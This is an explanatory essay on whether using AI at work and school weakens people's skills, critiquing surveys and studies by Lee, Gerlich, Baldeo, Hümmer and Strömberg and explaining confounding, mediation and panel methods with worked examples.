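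Time pressure, which 44 people mentioned, is another possible explanation. One sales representative had a daily quota and no time to think about the AI's output. That person might have thought just as little about emails written without AI.

The study is better known for its results on effort. Participants compared the effort of six mental activities with and without AI, from recalling facts to evaluating ideas. They reported less effort with AI in most examples, from 55% for evaluating to 79% for comprehension, which covers organising and summarising ideas. Evaluating was also the activity that most often took more effort with AI, in about 16% of examples, compared with around 4% or 5% for each of the others. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to look for relevant laws found that it made things up to support his argument, and checking took valuable time.

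People may put less effort into a task because it is easy or because they are good at it. An experienced accountant, for example, reconciles a set of accounts with less effort than a trainee. Putting less effort into a task once doesn't weaken a skill, but doing so for years might, and regular tests could reveal it. Lee and colleagues questioned people once and didn't test their thinking, so their data cannot show whether reduced effort had weakened anyone's ability.

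Less effort also doesn't always mean less thinking. Lee and colleagues list four possible interpretations. People may think as much as before with support from the AI, hand the thinking over to it, or think less. They may also mistake an easier task for easier critical thinking, which the researchers noticed some participants doing, often when they were happy with the AI's answer.

Older research on automation suggests that people who lose routine practice may be unprepared when something unusual happens. Lee and colleagues think that, in the long run, workers who think critically only when the stakes are high face the same risk. Their survey also contains a few hints that using AI may help people build skills. One man studied all of ChatGPT's corrections to an email and said that his later emails needed fewer. But only 13 participants mentioned building skills as a reason for thinking critically,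 while 116 mentioned wanting to avoid a bad outcome.

Writing in Fortune, Berger (2025) summarised the study as linking heavy dependence on AI tools with "weaker critical thinking". That sounds like a lost ability, but participants had reported thinking critically on fewer of the tasks where they trusted the AI. Of the participants, 72% were under 35 and all used AI regularly, so the results may not describe older workers or people who rarely use AI.

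### What workers do with the output

People can probably remember whether they rewrote a document better than they can remember how hard they thought about it. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) covers ten common work tasks, such as analysing data and keeping records. Employed Americans reported using 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, revising 27% more extensively, and heavily reworking or mostly redoing 5%.

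In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), 86% of 20,000 knowledge workers who use AI, surveyed in ten countries, said they treat its output as a starting point and "stay responsible for the thinking".

One percentage counts outputs and the other counts people, so both could be right. An analyst who reads a draft carefully, checks two figures and changes one word has treated it as a starting point, but Epoch AI would record a minor edit. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses a text without changing it may have judged it critically first. Epoch AI also cautions that the amount of editing doesn't directly measure quality. Workers might leave a draft alone because it is good, because they are in a hurry or because they can't see what is wrong with it.

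Microsoft's wording nevertheless makes it easy to agree, because few people would tell a researcher that they leave the responsibility for their thinking to a machine. Microsoft also sells Copilot, so it has an interest in showing that its customers remain in charge. When GoTo asked employees less flattering questions, 55% admitted that they don't always review AI output for high-stakes work, and 43% said they had used output that they suspected was poor or contained errors.

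Microsoft also asked AI users whether they deliberately do some work without AI to keep their skills sharp. About a third said they do: 43% of those it calls "Frontier Professionals", who make up 16% of users, and 30% of the others. Microsoft presents the gap as evidence that its most advanced users "refuse to outsource their thinking". But it identified these users from their own accounts of how they work, so people who tend to report good habits would be more likely both to qualify for the group and to say that they practise without AI. Microsoft also cautions in its notes that its analysis of AI's benefits relies on answers each person gave at a single time, and cannot establish causes.

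Surveys of AI users may miss some people who lose practice because someone else uses AI. Epoch AI found that 20% of employed adults say AI now handles at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor, most often data analysis. If a manager used to give that analysis to a junior colleague, the manager may lose no skill, but the junior has one fewer chance to learn and may never connect this with AI or know that the task exists. Many workers are wary of juniors using AI, and 35% of those in SurveyMonkey's poll would ban them from using it altogether, but a ban would not help a junior whose manager now gives the work to a chatbot.

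### What employers say

Employers, by contrast, mostly report which skills their businesses need. In late 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries. It spoke to the person in each firm with the best overview of its technology, often the owner. The OECD's *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* reports that 20% said generative AI had increased the need for highly skilled workers relative to less skilled ones, while 9% said it had reduced it. Data analysis and creativity had gained the most importance.

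OECD's *AI and skills* quotes the question about individual skills, which asked employers whether generative AI had made each skill "more important, less important" or no different in importance "for workers in your industry". This question is more balanced than GoTo's and SurveyMonkey's because employers could answer in either direction. But some answers came from firms that did not use generative AI, whose owners must have relied on what they had seen or read elsewhere.

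In an earlier question about AI in general, the OECD asked firms that had adopted AI whether the technology had "made it more important" to have highly educated workers. More than half of those in manufacturing and finance said yes. The question did not mention that such workers might have become less important, so the result is probably biased towards rising demand.

When the OECD asked managers in Germany, France, Italy and Spain about algorithmic management, 20% said that it reduced the need for managers to have empathy and 12% said that it increased the need. Algorithmic management is software that helps to direct, monitor or evaluate staff, and it need not involve generative AI.

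These answers describe the skills that jobs require, which can change without any change in workers' abilities. A manager whose software now draws up the rota may need less empathy for that task but still be as kind as before. The owner of a small engineering firm may say that data interpretation has become more important because a chatbot now produces charts that somebody has to read. Her staff may be getting better or worse at reading them, or she may be planning to hire someone who already can.

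Generative AI can help a firm make up for a skill shortage without making its staff more skilled. Among small firms that used generative AI and had experienced a skill gap, 39% told the OECD that AI had helped to compensate for it. For example, staff who write poor English can now send customers polished emails, but they may write no better without the tool than they did before. Their employer also has less reason to pay for a writing course. No more than a third of the firms using generative AI were training their staff to use it.

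## Why heavier users can score lower without AI being the cause

Some researchers have compared the thinking of heavy and light AI users rather than just asking for opinions. Two of the most-cited studies are cross-sectional. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people and concluded that frequent use of AI tools goes with weaker critical thinking. Sarah Baldeo, who runs an AI consultancy, published results from 1,923 workers in April 2026, and the journal retracted them five months later.

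### How Gerlich measured AI use and critical thinking

Gerlich advertised his questionnaire on social media in the United Kingdom. Of his participants, 48% had a doctorate and 27% had a master's degree, so the sample was far more educated than the British population. He calculated that 384 answers would be enough for a 5% margin of error, but that formula assumes a random sample, which his was not.

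His question on AI use gave virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, and none of the 23 questions mentions ChatGPT or writing text. Someone who asks a smart speaker for directions every day could count as a heavier user than someone who has Claude write a report once a week. The five questions on cognitive offloading cover things like searching with Google, keeping reminders on a phone and looking up an answer before trying to work it out, and do not mention AI. One asks whether technology has made information faster to find than in the past, which almost anybody could agree with.

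The critical-thinking score consists entirely of self-ratings. None of Gerlich's eight questions has a right answer, although he describes the score as partly "assessed" and names the Halpern test as one of its bases. Participants rated themselves from 1 to 6 on, for example, how often they evaluate sources or how confident they are that they can spot fake news. Half of the questions concern information from AI tools, such as how often people question the motives behind that information. Someone who never uses AI could truthfully answer "never" and get a low score, which would make AI users look better by comparison.

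Gerlich reports two correlations between AI use and critical thinking, −0.49 and −0.68, and does not explain the difference. The smaller figure may describe only the single question about evaluating sources, for which he also gives −0.494. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that one measure accounts for, which is 24% for −0.49 and 46% for −0.68. Gerlich also ran a regression, which estimates how each factor relates to the score while holding the others constant. It included AI use and seven other terms and accounted for 24% of the differences in scores. Adding terms to a regression can't lower this share, so the −0.68 cannot describe the same scores as the regression.

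He also tried a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It accounted for 37% of the differences in critical thinking, but only 12% in cross-validation, which tests predictions on people left out when the model was built.

Gerlich's original paper printed the same table twice, once for critical thinking and once for "deep thinking activities" such as reading books and solving puzzles. His *Correction* (September 2025) gives a new table for deep thinking activities, and he says the mistake did not affect his conclusions. However, the new table has the same figures for education as the critical-thinking table, to two decimal places. Two different outcomes are unlikely to produce identical figures, so the critical-thinking table probably still contains results for the wrong question. It attributes about 86% of the differences in critical thinking to education, which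 is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.34 between the two that he reports elsewhere. He presents the table as a comparison of people with different levels of AI use, but it has no row for AI use.

Gerlich acknowledges that he relied on self-reports and that his sample may be biased. He also took every score from one questionnaire, so shared-method bias could explain part of the link between heavier AI use and lower critical thinking scores. His results are weak evidence that heavier AI users think less critically, and even a reliable correlation wouldn't show why.

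### A retracted study with two opposite headlines

Baldeo's paper, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliance and Executive Function Attenuation*, appeared in Technology, Mind, and Behavior, a journal of the American Psychological Association. The journal retracted it after she refused to share her data with the editors, according to *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026) from Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research. Its figures are no longer usable as evidence for or against AI, but readers are likely to come across the press coverage from April, which is still online.

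Baldeo recruited working adults in the United States and Canada through LinkedIn, online forums, professional networks and direct invitations. AfroTech quotes her as saying she aimed to sample people who already used generative AI in their daily work, which left few light users or non-users to compare them with. Participants used any AI model they liked on ten simulated work tasks, such as ranking competing projects or revising a plan when a new constraint appeared.

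The paper's title mentions executive function, the set of abilities people use to plan, concentrate and switch between tasks, but Baldeo did not test it. According to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI*, Ian Hussey of the University of Bern pointed out that she had measured only confidence and reliance on AI. The ten tasks also could not show how well people perform without AI, because participants used AI to do them.

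Baldeo's main result was that people who accepted AI's suggestions with little revision were less confident in their reasoning than people who modified or rejected them. Journalists and Baldeo's company presented this result in opposite ways. *TIME* ran the headline "Letting AI do your work erodes your confidence", which Observatorio Global UDLAP, a university news digest, cites. Futurism's *Battle of Wits* warned that chatbots can reduce users' confidence in their abilities. But on the day of publication ID Quotient (2026), which Baldeo founded and heads, announced that "the real story is not that AI weakens thinking". The firm sells custom AI tools, strategy services and workshops, so it benefits when employers believe that AI helps people who use it properly.

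Sandra Grinschgl, who studies cognitive offloading at Bern, had noticed that the bars in one chart did not match their labels. She, Hussey and their colleague Malte Elson then found that the results "appear to be mathematically impossible". Elson also doubted that Baldeo could have recruited about 600 senior leaders, who rarely take part in research. Baldeo blamed the chart on a rendering error. In July, while the investigation was under way, her firm issued a press release, *Study Suggests That AI May Act as a "Cognitive Amplifier"* (2026), announcing an expanded manuscript on the same 1,923 adults. A claim that cites 1,923 workers may therefore come from either version.

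Even sound data would not have shown that accepting AI's suggestions makes people less confident, because experience alone could produce the whole association. An experienced project manager can see what is wrong with a suggested schedule, so she changes it, but she was already confident before she opened the chatbot. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) gives some separate support for the idea that passive use changes how people feel. It describes a study of about 270 professionals who did writing tasks with and without AI. Copying AI's answers lowered their sense of owning the work by nearly 20%, while using AI to develop their own ideas gave ratings similar to working alone. But this study, too, measured how people felt about their work, not how well they could do it.

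### Age

Younger people use AI more. In a Pew Research Center survey from early 2025, 58% of Americans under 30 had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. In Gerlich's sample, people aged 17 to 25 used AI tools the most and had the lowest critical-thinking scores. If younger people score lower on a test for reasons unrelated to AI, age is a confounder and will make AI look harmful.

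Suppose 500 young people have an average score of 60 and 80% of them use AI, while 500 older people have an average score of 70 and 20% of them use AI. AI has no effect on anyone's score. The 500 users are 400 young people and 100 older ones, so their average is (400 × 60 + 100 × 70) ÷ 500 = 62. The 500 non-users are 100 young people and 400 older ones, so their average is 68.

| | AI users | Non-users |
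|---|---|---|
| Young | 60 (400 people) | 60 (100 people) |
| Older | 70 (100 people) | 70 (400 people) |
| **Everyone** | **62** | **68** |

The six-point gap disappears when young users are compared with young non-users, and older users with older non-users. Statistical adjustment makes essentially the same comparison, and it works well for age because people usually know their age and report it honestly. It works less well when the age bands are wide. Gerlich, for example, grouped everyone from 26 to 45 as middle-aged for some comparisons, though a 27-year-old and a 44-year-old may differ in both AI use and experience.

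Gerlich writes that AI use predicts critical thinking "even when controlling for demographic variables", but education is the only demographic variable in his regression. He left out age, although he had asked about it and found that it was related to critical thinking scores. Authors sometimes leave out variables they collected, so readers of any study can check the regression table to see which ones were included.

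Age can bias the results in either direction, depending on the test. Older adults tend to do better on vocabulary and general knowledge, and younger adults on tests of speed and working memory. Because AI users tend to be younger, a study that used a speed test and ignored age would probably make them look sharper than they are.

### Education and family background

Comparisons that ignore education usually make AI's effect on reasoning look better than it is, because college graduates are more likely to use AI and also tend to score higher on reasoning tests. In the same Pew survey, about half of American college graduates had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of people who had not gone beyond high school.

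Suppose again that AI has no effect on scores, and that 500 graduates score 75 on average and 60% of them use AI, while 500 other people average 60 and 30% of them use it.

| | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 75 (300 people) | 75 (200 people) |
| Others | 60 (150 people) | 60 (350 people) |
| **Everyone** | **70** | **about 65.5** |

A headline could report that AI users think better, by 4.5 points. But if AI lowered every user's score by that much, the two groups would score about the same, and the comparison would hide the harm.

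In Gerlich's sample, however, the more educated people used AI tools less (a correlation of −0.34). His broad definition of an AI tool may be one reason, and so may the way he recruited people. Whatever the reason, education makes AI look worse in his data, not better. Multiplying a confounder's correlation with AI use by its correlation with ability shows roughly how large a link it creates by itself. For education in Gerlich's sample, that is −0.34 × 0.34, or about −0.12. The standard formula for a partial correlation, which removes the influence of a third factor, gives

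adjusted r = (r between AI use and thinking − product of the two confounder correlations) ÷ √((1 − 0.34²) × (1 − 0.34²))

and so (−0.49 + 0.12) ÷ 0.88, or about −0.42. Education explains only a small part of the original −0.49.

The same multiplication can show when a correlation is too strong to dismiss easily as confounding. To produce −0.49 alone, a single confounder would need a correlation of about 0.7 in size with both AI use and critical thinking, and few background characteristics are related that strongly to either. But several weaker confounders can add up, and in Gerlich's survey, how people tend to answer questionnaires could also have strengthened the correlation.

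Researchers can adjust for education only as well as they measure it. The category "graduate" includes people from very different courses and universities, and two people with the same degree may have grown up with very different amounts of money and books at home. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), which covers more than 500 studies, warns that socioeconomic status and environment often influence both technology use and cognitive outcomes. Questions about parents' education and income help, but few surveys about AI at work include them.

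### Occupation

In Allen's figures, AI use is far more common among information workers than among hotel and restaurant staff. Employers in publishing or software hire people partly for their reading and reasoning, and the work then gives them daily practice. A comparison across the whole workforce will therefore tend to make AI users look more able. In a sample with many students and many senior managers, like Gerlich's, heavier users can instead look less able, because students are likely to use AI a lot and have less experience.

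Comparing people with the same occupation removes much of this bias, but an occupation code can cover very different work. One claims analyst may spend the day writing reports while another phones customers, and the one who writes has more reason to use ChatGPT and more practice at writing. Asking people what they do in a typical week allows a better adjustment than asking for their job title.

Occupation also affects what people say about their skills. In Anthropic research described in TIME (2026), students, teachers and academics were especially likely to report both learning benefits from AI and concern about cognitive atrophy. Tradespeople often mentioned learning benefits but hardly ever atrophy. An electrician who asks Claude about a wiring regulation still has to do the wiring, so her skills may be at less risk. She may also think about her cognitive abilities less often than an academic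 does. A survey with few tradespeople would make worry about lost skills seem more common than it is.

### Harder tasks and heavier workloads

People often turn to AI when the work is difficult, so heavier users may score lower because their work is harder. Similarly, in drug studies, patients on the strongest medicine may die more often because doctors gave it to the sickest patients.

Suppose an insurance office handles 1,000 routine claims, 2% of which contain an error, and 1,000 complex claims, 10% of which do. The staff use AI for 20% of the routine claims and 60% of the complex ones, and it doesn't affect their accuracy. The 800 claims handled with AI contain 64 errors (8%), and the 1,200 handled without it contain 56 (about 4.7%). The error rate is higher with AI only because the staff use it more often for complex claims.

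This bias makes AI look harmful when people save it for difficult work. If they use it mainly for routine emails, as some of the workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues did, the bias makes AI look better. Researchers can adjust for difficulty if someone recorded it for each claim before anyone decided whether to use AI. Rating difficulty afterwards is risky, because a claim that took ten minutes with ChatGPT may seem to have been easy all along. Researchers who have only each worker's average number of errors cannot adjust for difficulty.

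Workload can also affect both AI use and performance. *ChatGPT linked to declining academic performance and memory loss in new study* (Dolan, 2024) reports that students tended to turn to ChatGPT when they had more academic work and less time, and that reliance on it was linked to procrastination, memory loss and declining academic performance. A student with three deadlines in one week might well sleep badly, forget things and get lower marks with or without ChatGPT, and she would also have more reason to use it. Asking about deadlines or hours worked helps researchers account for this, but people under pressure may describe the same workload as heavier than others would.

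### When ability influences use

In each case so far, a third factor has affected both AI use and test scores. In reverse causation, ability affects AI use. Suppose 500 strong reasoners average 75 on a test and 500 weaker ones average 55. If 30% of the strong reasoners and 50% of the weaker ones use AI, the users will average 62.5 and the non-users about 66.7, even though AI has not changed anyone's score.

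The direction of this bias is hard to predict. Weaker workers may have more to gain from AI, as the newer customer-support agents did. But strong workers may be curious about new software, or have managers who trust them to try it. If strong workers take up AI first and others follow, the bias could change direction from one year to the next.

To adjust for ability, a researcher needs a measure from before people started using AI, such as an old entrance test or school grades. She can't use the test score from a cross-sectional study, because that is the result she is trying to explain, and comparing only people with the same score would hide any difference. Old grades are a rough guide to what a 45-year-old could do just before ChatGPT appeared, so adjusting for them would leave some of the bias.

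### Personality and mood

Personality may affect both how much students use AI and how well they perform. Dolan (2025), in *Too much ChatGPT?*, reports a study in which more conscientious students used generative AI less often. Students who used AI for academic tasks also tended to have less confidence in their abilities, worse academic performance and greater feelings of helplessness. Conscientious students tend to get better grades anyway, and they might avoid AI because they like to do their own work or worry about breaking the rules. Heavier users could then have lower grades because they are less conscientious, even if AI did them no harm.

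People also differ in how much they enjoy hard thinking. Someone who likes puzzles may use ChatGPT to find objections to her own argument, while someone who dislikes them may ask it for the answer. Both might report daily use. The first would probably do better on a reasoning test, and a researcher might attribute the difference to how she uses AI, even though it existed before either of them started using ChatGPT.

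Personality questionnaires let researchers adjust for some of the differences between heavier and lighter users. They are short and easy to add to a survey, and personality changes slowly enough that a score collected today is probably a good guide to what someone was like three years ago. However, the same person reports both their AI use and their personality. A student who has just admitted to relying on ChatGPT may then describe herself as less diligent, so the adjustment might remove too much of the gap in scores.

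Low mood is likely to bias results in the same direction. Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 20,000 American adults and found more depressive symptoms among people who used generative AI daily. Depression can impair concentration and memory, and it lowers people's opinion of themselves. Daily users might therefore score lower on a test, and lower still on self-ratings such as Gerlich's, even if AI had not reduced their skills.

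It is unclear why Perlis and colleagues found an association between AI use and low mood. Lonely or depressed people may turn to a chatbot for company, heavy use may worsen mood, or a third factor such as unemployment may affect both. If low mood came first, researchers should adjust for a depression score. But if AI use worsened people's mood, adjusting would hide some of the harm, because the lower mood is part of AI's effect. One survey cannot show which came first, so researchers can reasonably report results with and without the adjustment and see how much they differ.

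### Jobs that change when AI arrives

Employers usually change other things when they introduce AI. An insurance company that buys Copilot licences may also cancel the weekly meeting where senior staff reviewed drafts and raise the number of reports each analyst has to finish. A year later, its analysts might do worse on a writing test than analysts at a company without Copilot. They might have lost skill because Copilot wrote their drafts, because senior staff stopped reviewing their work, or because they had less time for each report.

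When a company adopts AI and redesigns jobs at the same time, AI looks harmful if the redesign takes away feedback or practice, and helpful if it gives people more interesting cases and better training. Statistical adjustment usually can't separate the two effects, because everyone at that company got both changes and nobody at the comparison company got either. A researcher would need some offices that reorganised without AI, or some that got AI without reorganising. Comparing the change at adopting firms with the change elsewhere (difference-in-differences) doesn't solve this, since the redesign and the AI use began together.

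Whether the redesign counts as bias depends on the question being asked. The cancelled meeting is irrelevant to a worker's decision about whether to use Copilot, because she will lose it either way. But if a government wants to know what happens to skills when firms adopt AI, the cancelled meeting may be one of the main effects. A study can answer one of these questions well and be misleading about the other.

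### Skills that were falling already

Adults' skills had stopped improving in many rich countries before chatbots arrived. In the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, average literacy scores rose significantly between the 2011–12 and 2022–23 rounds only in Denmark and Finland, and they stayed level or fell in most other countries. In the United States they fell by about 12 points, on a 500-point scale, between 2017 and 2023. ChatGPT came out in late November 2022, partway through testing for the latest round, so it can have caused almost none of the decline.

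These trends are a problem mainly for claims that compare people today with people in, say, 2018. If scores were already falling by two points a year, they would have dropped ten points over five years anyway. Checking for this requires scores from several different years before 2022, because two tests taken a decade apart cannot show when a decline began or whether it sped up.

A general decline in scores biases a single-year comparison of users and non-users only if it affected the two groups differently, which it may have. In many countries the scores of the weakest readers fell more than those of the strongest, and adults with little education are among those least likely to use AI. Falling scores among these adults would lower the average for non-users and make AI look better. Adjusting for education and age removes some of this bias, and also adjusting for each person's score from before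 2022 would remove more.

### Why mediation analysis cannot show a chain of causes

Gerlich also tried to show how AI weakens critical thinking. He used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. Each extra point of AI use was associated with a critical-thinking score 0.42 lower. When he held cognitive offloading constant, the difference shrank to 0.17. He attributed the other 0.25, about 60% of the total, to AI use leading people to offload more, which in turn leads them to think less critically.

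That order is an assumption of the method, and the calculation cannot test it. Suppose instead that people who don't like to think critically offload whatever they can, and so end up using more AI tools. A reader can run this reversed chain on the correlations that Gerlich published. In the original order, using the larger set of correlations, the link between offloading and critical thinking with AI use held constant is

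(−0.75 + 0.68 × 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72²) = −0.54

Multiplying this by the 0.72 correlation between AI use and offloading gives −0.39, which is 57% of the total link of −0.68. The same steps in reverse order give 53%.

| | Smaller set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and offloading | +0.89 | +0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |
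| Share through offloading if AI use comes first | 38% | 57% |
| Share through offloading if critical thinking comes first | 83% | 53% |

The two chains do about equally well with the larger set, and the reversed chain looks much stronger with the smaller set. This advantage isn't evidence for the reversed chain, because the shares depend heavily on how similar the measures are. A correlation of 0.89 between AI use and offloading is about what one would expect from two versions of the same question, since someone who often uses a virtual assistant to find information will naturally say that she often looks things up.

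Mediation analysis can also mislead when a confounder affects both offloading and critical thinking, even if that confounder has nothing to do with AI use. A busy parent may keep every appointment on her phone and have no time to compare news sources. Her answers would strengthen the apparent link between offloading and poor thinking, and so the apparent chain from AI use through offloading to poor thinking. Even randomly assigning who gets AI would not remove this problem, because people would still choose how much to offload.

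A more convincing study would measure AI use first, offloading some months later and critical thinking later still, with earlier scores for all three. It would test people's critical thinking without AI and include questions specifically about offloading to AI. Gerlich calls for experiments and for studies that follow people over several years, although he writes that his survey "confirmed" the chain.

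### Why adjusting for a consequence of AI use misleads

An adjustment that removes a false effect in one study can remove a real one in another, even when the two studies have identical numbers, so adjusting for everything a survey collected is not always safe.

Suppose the 500 "young" people in the age example are instead people who do little writing without AI, and the 500 "older" people are those who do a lot. Users still average 62 and non-users 68, and comparing people with the same amount of practice still removes the gap. But if users practise less because of AI, then AI caused the six-point gap by replacing their practice, and adjusting for practice hides the very harm that people worry about.

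Researchers cannot tell from the data which case applies, because the two tables are the same. They have to know what came first. Using AI can't change someone's age, so adjusting for age is safe. But it can easily change how much they write, how long they spend on a task, how confident they feel and which duties their manager gives them. A study that adjusts for any of these no longer estimates the whole effect of using AI.

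Gerlich's regression holds several such factors constant, including how often people read books, solve puzzles or take part in debates. People who use AI heavily may do less of all three. It also controls for how much people trust AI, how far they rely on it for decisions and whether they think it saves time. His main coefficient for AI use, −1.76, therefore compares people who use AI more but do not trust it or rely on it any more than others do, and such people may be rare. The coefficient for relying on AI in decisions was positive (1.05), which at face value would mean that people who rely on AI for more of their decisions think more critically.

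Adjusting for a consequence of AI use can also create a link where there was none. Suppose a firm has 250 strong writers who use AI, 250 strong writers who don't, 250 weak writers who use AI and 250 weak writers who don't, so writing skill and AI use are unrelated. The firm promotes everyone who writes well or uses AI to produce good reports. All 250 promoted non-users are strong writers, but only 250 of the 500 promoted users are. A researcher who studied only the promoted staff would find that AI users write worse on average, although AI had not changed anyone's writing.

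## Studies that follow the same people over time

A panel study measures the same people several times, so researchers can compare each person's results over time. If an analyst scores 70 on a writing test before she starts using ChatGPT and 62 a year later, her schooling and family background can't explain the fall, because neither has changed. With a single survey, researchers can adjust only for the differences they asked about.

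### How a panel removes lasting differences

Researchers often write the idea as an equation:

Y(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + β × Use(i,t) + error

Y(i,t) is the score of person i at time t. a(i) stands for everything about her that stays the same during the study, such as her upbringing and most of her personality. b(t) stands for whatever shifts everyone's score at time t, such as an unusually hard test. Use(i,t) is 1 if she is using AI by time t and 0 otherwise, and β is the effect of using it. The error covers the rest, such as a bad night's sleep or a lucky guess.

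Subtracting a person's first score from their second removes a(i), because it is the same in both. The researcher doesn't have to measure a(i) or know what it contains. To remove b(t) as well, the researcher needs people whose AI use did not change. Difference-in-differences compares the change in their scores with the change among people whose AI use changed. Suppose a firm has its analysts take a test without AI in January and again in July, and some of them start using AI in between.

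| | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| Not yet adopters | 70 | 71 | +1 |
| **Difference between the changes** | | | **−9** |

The analysts who had not yet adopted AI gained a point, perhaps because they remembered the test. Without AI, the adopters should have gained a point too, but they lost eight, so the estimate of β is −9. The two groups don't need to start with the same score. If the adopters had gone from 60 to 52, the estimate would be the same.

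The calculation assumes that, without AI, both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. Nobody can observe what the adopters would have scored without AI, but earlier test scores help in checking the assumption. If the adopters had scored 73 the previous July and the others 69, then in the half-year before anyone used AI, the adopters would have lost 3 points while the others gained 1. Had that 4-point difference continued, AI would account for only about 5 of the 9 points.

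Even when trends match before adoption, something else may change just as use begins. An analyst may lose interest in her job in March, start letting ChatGPT write her reports and stop trying on tests. The term a(i) removes her usual motivation but not the drop in it, so the estimate would attribute her lower scores to AI. Bad luck can bias the estimate the other way. A student who turns to AI after one unusually poor month would probably have recovered anyway, but the estimate would attribute the recovery to AI.

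Dropout distorts the estimate when the people who leave differ from those who stay. If 100 adopters lose 8 points on average, but the 20 who lost 20 points each never take the second test, the remaining 80 will have lost only 5 on average, and the estimate becomes −6. Gains from having taken the test before cancel out if they are equal in both groups, but not if one group started near the maximum score and had little room to improve.

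Measurement error also matters more in a panel. Subtracting a person's first score from their second removes most of the real differences between people but leaves the random errors of both tests. If each test has a reliability of 0.7 and the two correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the change between them is (0.7 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 0.25. A large panel can therefore estimate a group's average change well even if it gives little information about whether a particular worker has lost skill.

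### A three-wave survey without a baseline

Repeated surveys bring these advantages only if they measure the outcome more than once. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 589 people in three waves, two weeks apart, but asked about each topic in only one wave. Most were university students, and about 73 were young professionals.

In the first wave, participants rated how they used AI. Zhu and colleagues distinguish dependent offloading, in which people hand the core thinking to AI, from autonomous offloading, in which they use its output as material for their own thinking. A typical statement for dependent offloading was "I prefer to let AI generate the complete answer directly". The second wave covered participants' motivation, how far they let AI decide what mattered, and the immediate benefits they noticed. In the third, they rated their creativity,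 depth of thinking, independence of judgment and ability to do similar tasks without AI.

People who reported more dependent offloading gave themselves lower ratings four weeks later, with correlations from −0.13 for creativity to −0.30 for independent judgment. Autonomous offloading correlated with higher ratings (+0.14 to +0.28). The two habits were almost unrelated (0.08), so someone who often asks AI for complete answers may also often use it to develop their own ideas. Both habits correlated equally with saying that AI made work faster and easier (0.22 each). If the ratings are accurate, people can't tell which habit they have from how helpful AI feels.

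Without ratings from before the first wave, nobody can say whether anyone's ability changed. A student who already felt unable to write an essay alone would be likely to ask for complete answers in the first wave and to report low ability in the third. The gap between waves reduces the influence of a passing mood, but people who tend to rate themselves highly will do so in every wave. Participants who said they regularly checked their own understanding while using AI also rated their later ability higher (0.33), a stronger link than for either kind of offloading. This could reflect a useful habit or just a tendency to rate oneself highly.

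Zhu and colleagues call their results initial correlational evidence. The study adds a useful distinction and shows that it matters for how people see themselves, but it did not test their ability. Asking the ability questions in the first wave as well would have taken a few minutes and let the researchers compare each person's answers over time.

### A six-month pilot with a misleading set of percentages

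In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over six months. Each time, they also gave them the same kinds of mathematical problems, which had right answers. Over that time, the share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%.

The abstract reports a "systematic accuracy decline", with figures of 95.2%, 81.0%, 66.7% and 47.8%. All four come from the third wave of the six-month study and run from the easiest problem to the hardest, so they don't show that skill declined over time.

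| Correct answers | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple percentage | 100% | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Right triangle | 85.0% | 95.5% | 81.0% |
| Probability | 65.0% | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Optimisation | 50.0% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| **All four problems** | **75.0%** | **76.1%** | **72.3%** |

The rows show hardly any change over time. The percentages are also based on very few people. In the third wave, 95.2% is 20 of 21 people and 47.8% is 11 of 23. Two more correct answers would have raised that wave's overall result from 72.3% to 74.7%.

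The third-wave accuracy figure for the hardest problem is uncertain. The 2026 paper gives 47.8% (11 of 23 people) in most places but 13.0% (3 of 23) in one summary table. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), the team's earlier paper on that wave, also gives 13.0%. If the lower figure is correct, accuracy on that problem did fall sharply, and the overall result for the wave would be about 63%.

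The pilot by Hümmer and colleagues couldn't show that anyone had lost skill, because participants were free to ask ChatGPT and their answers therefore measure assisted performance. People also dropped out and joined between waves, which had 21, 36 and then 23 participants. Comparing the averages therefore partly compares different people, and doesn't remove the lasting differences between them as a panel should. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers say its design can't establish causes.

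### 26,811 pupils and monthly exams

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in a county in central China, using 30 months of records between September 2022 and June 2025. The pupils sat closed-book exams, without AI, every month in seven or nine subjects. The local education bureau supplied the exam results, weekly homework scores and records of the time between opening an assignment online and submitting it.

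Hardly any pupils used generative AI at the start, but about 80% did by June 2025. The most popular tools were Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, which the pupils chose for themselves. Because pupils started using AI in different months, Strömberg and colleagues could compare the change in scores of each pupil who started with the change over the same months among pupils who never did.

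The records cover only a pupil's current school, so the study has three school years of data for just the 8,466 pupils in grades 9 and 12, and one year for those in grades 7 and 10. The average is about 20 months per pupil. Pupils who left school before the June 2025 survey are missing, so the measured losses would leave out any who left because of failing marks.

| Outcome | Which adopters | Change | In standard deviations |
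|---|---|---|---|
| Homework score | 6–10 months after starting | +18% | 1.9 |
| Homework time | 6–10 months after starting | 64 to 45 minutes (−30%) | |
| Monthly exams | 6–10 months after starting | −20% | 1.4 |
| Monthly exams | All months after starting | −13% | |
| High-school entrance exam | All adopters | −7% | |
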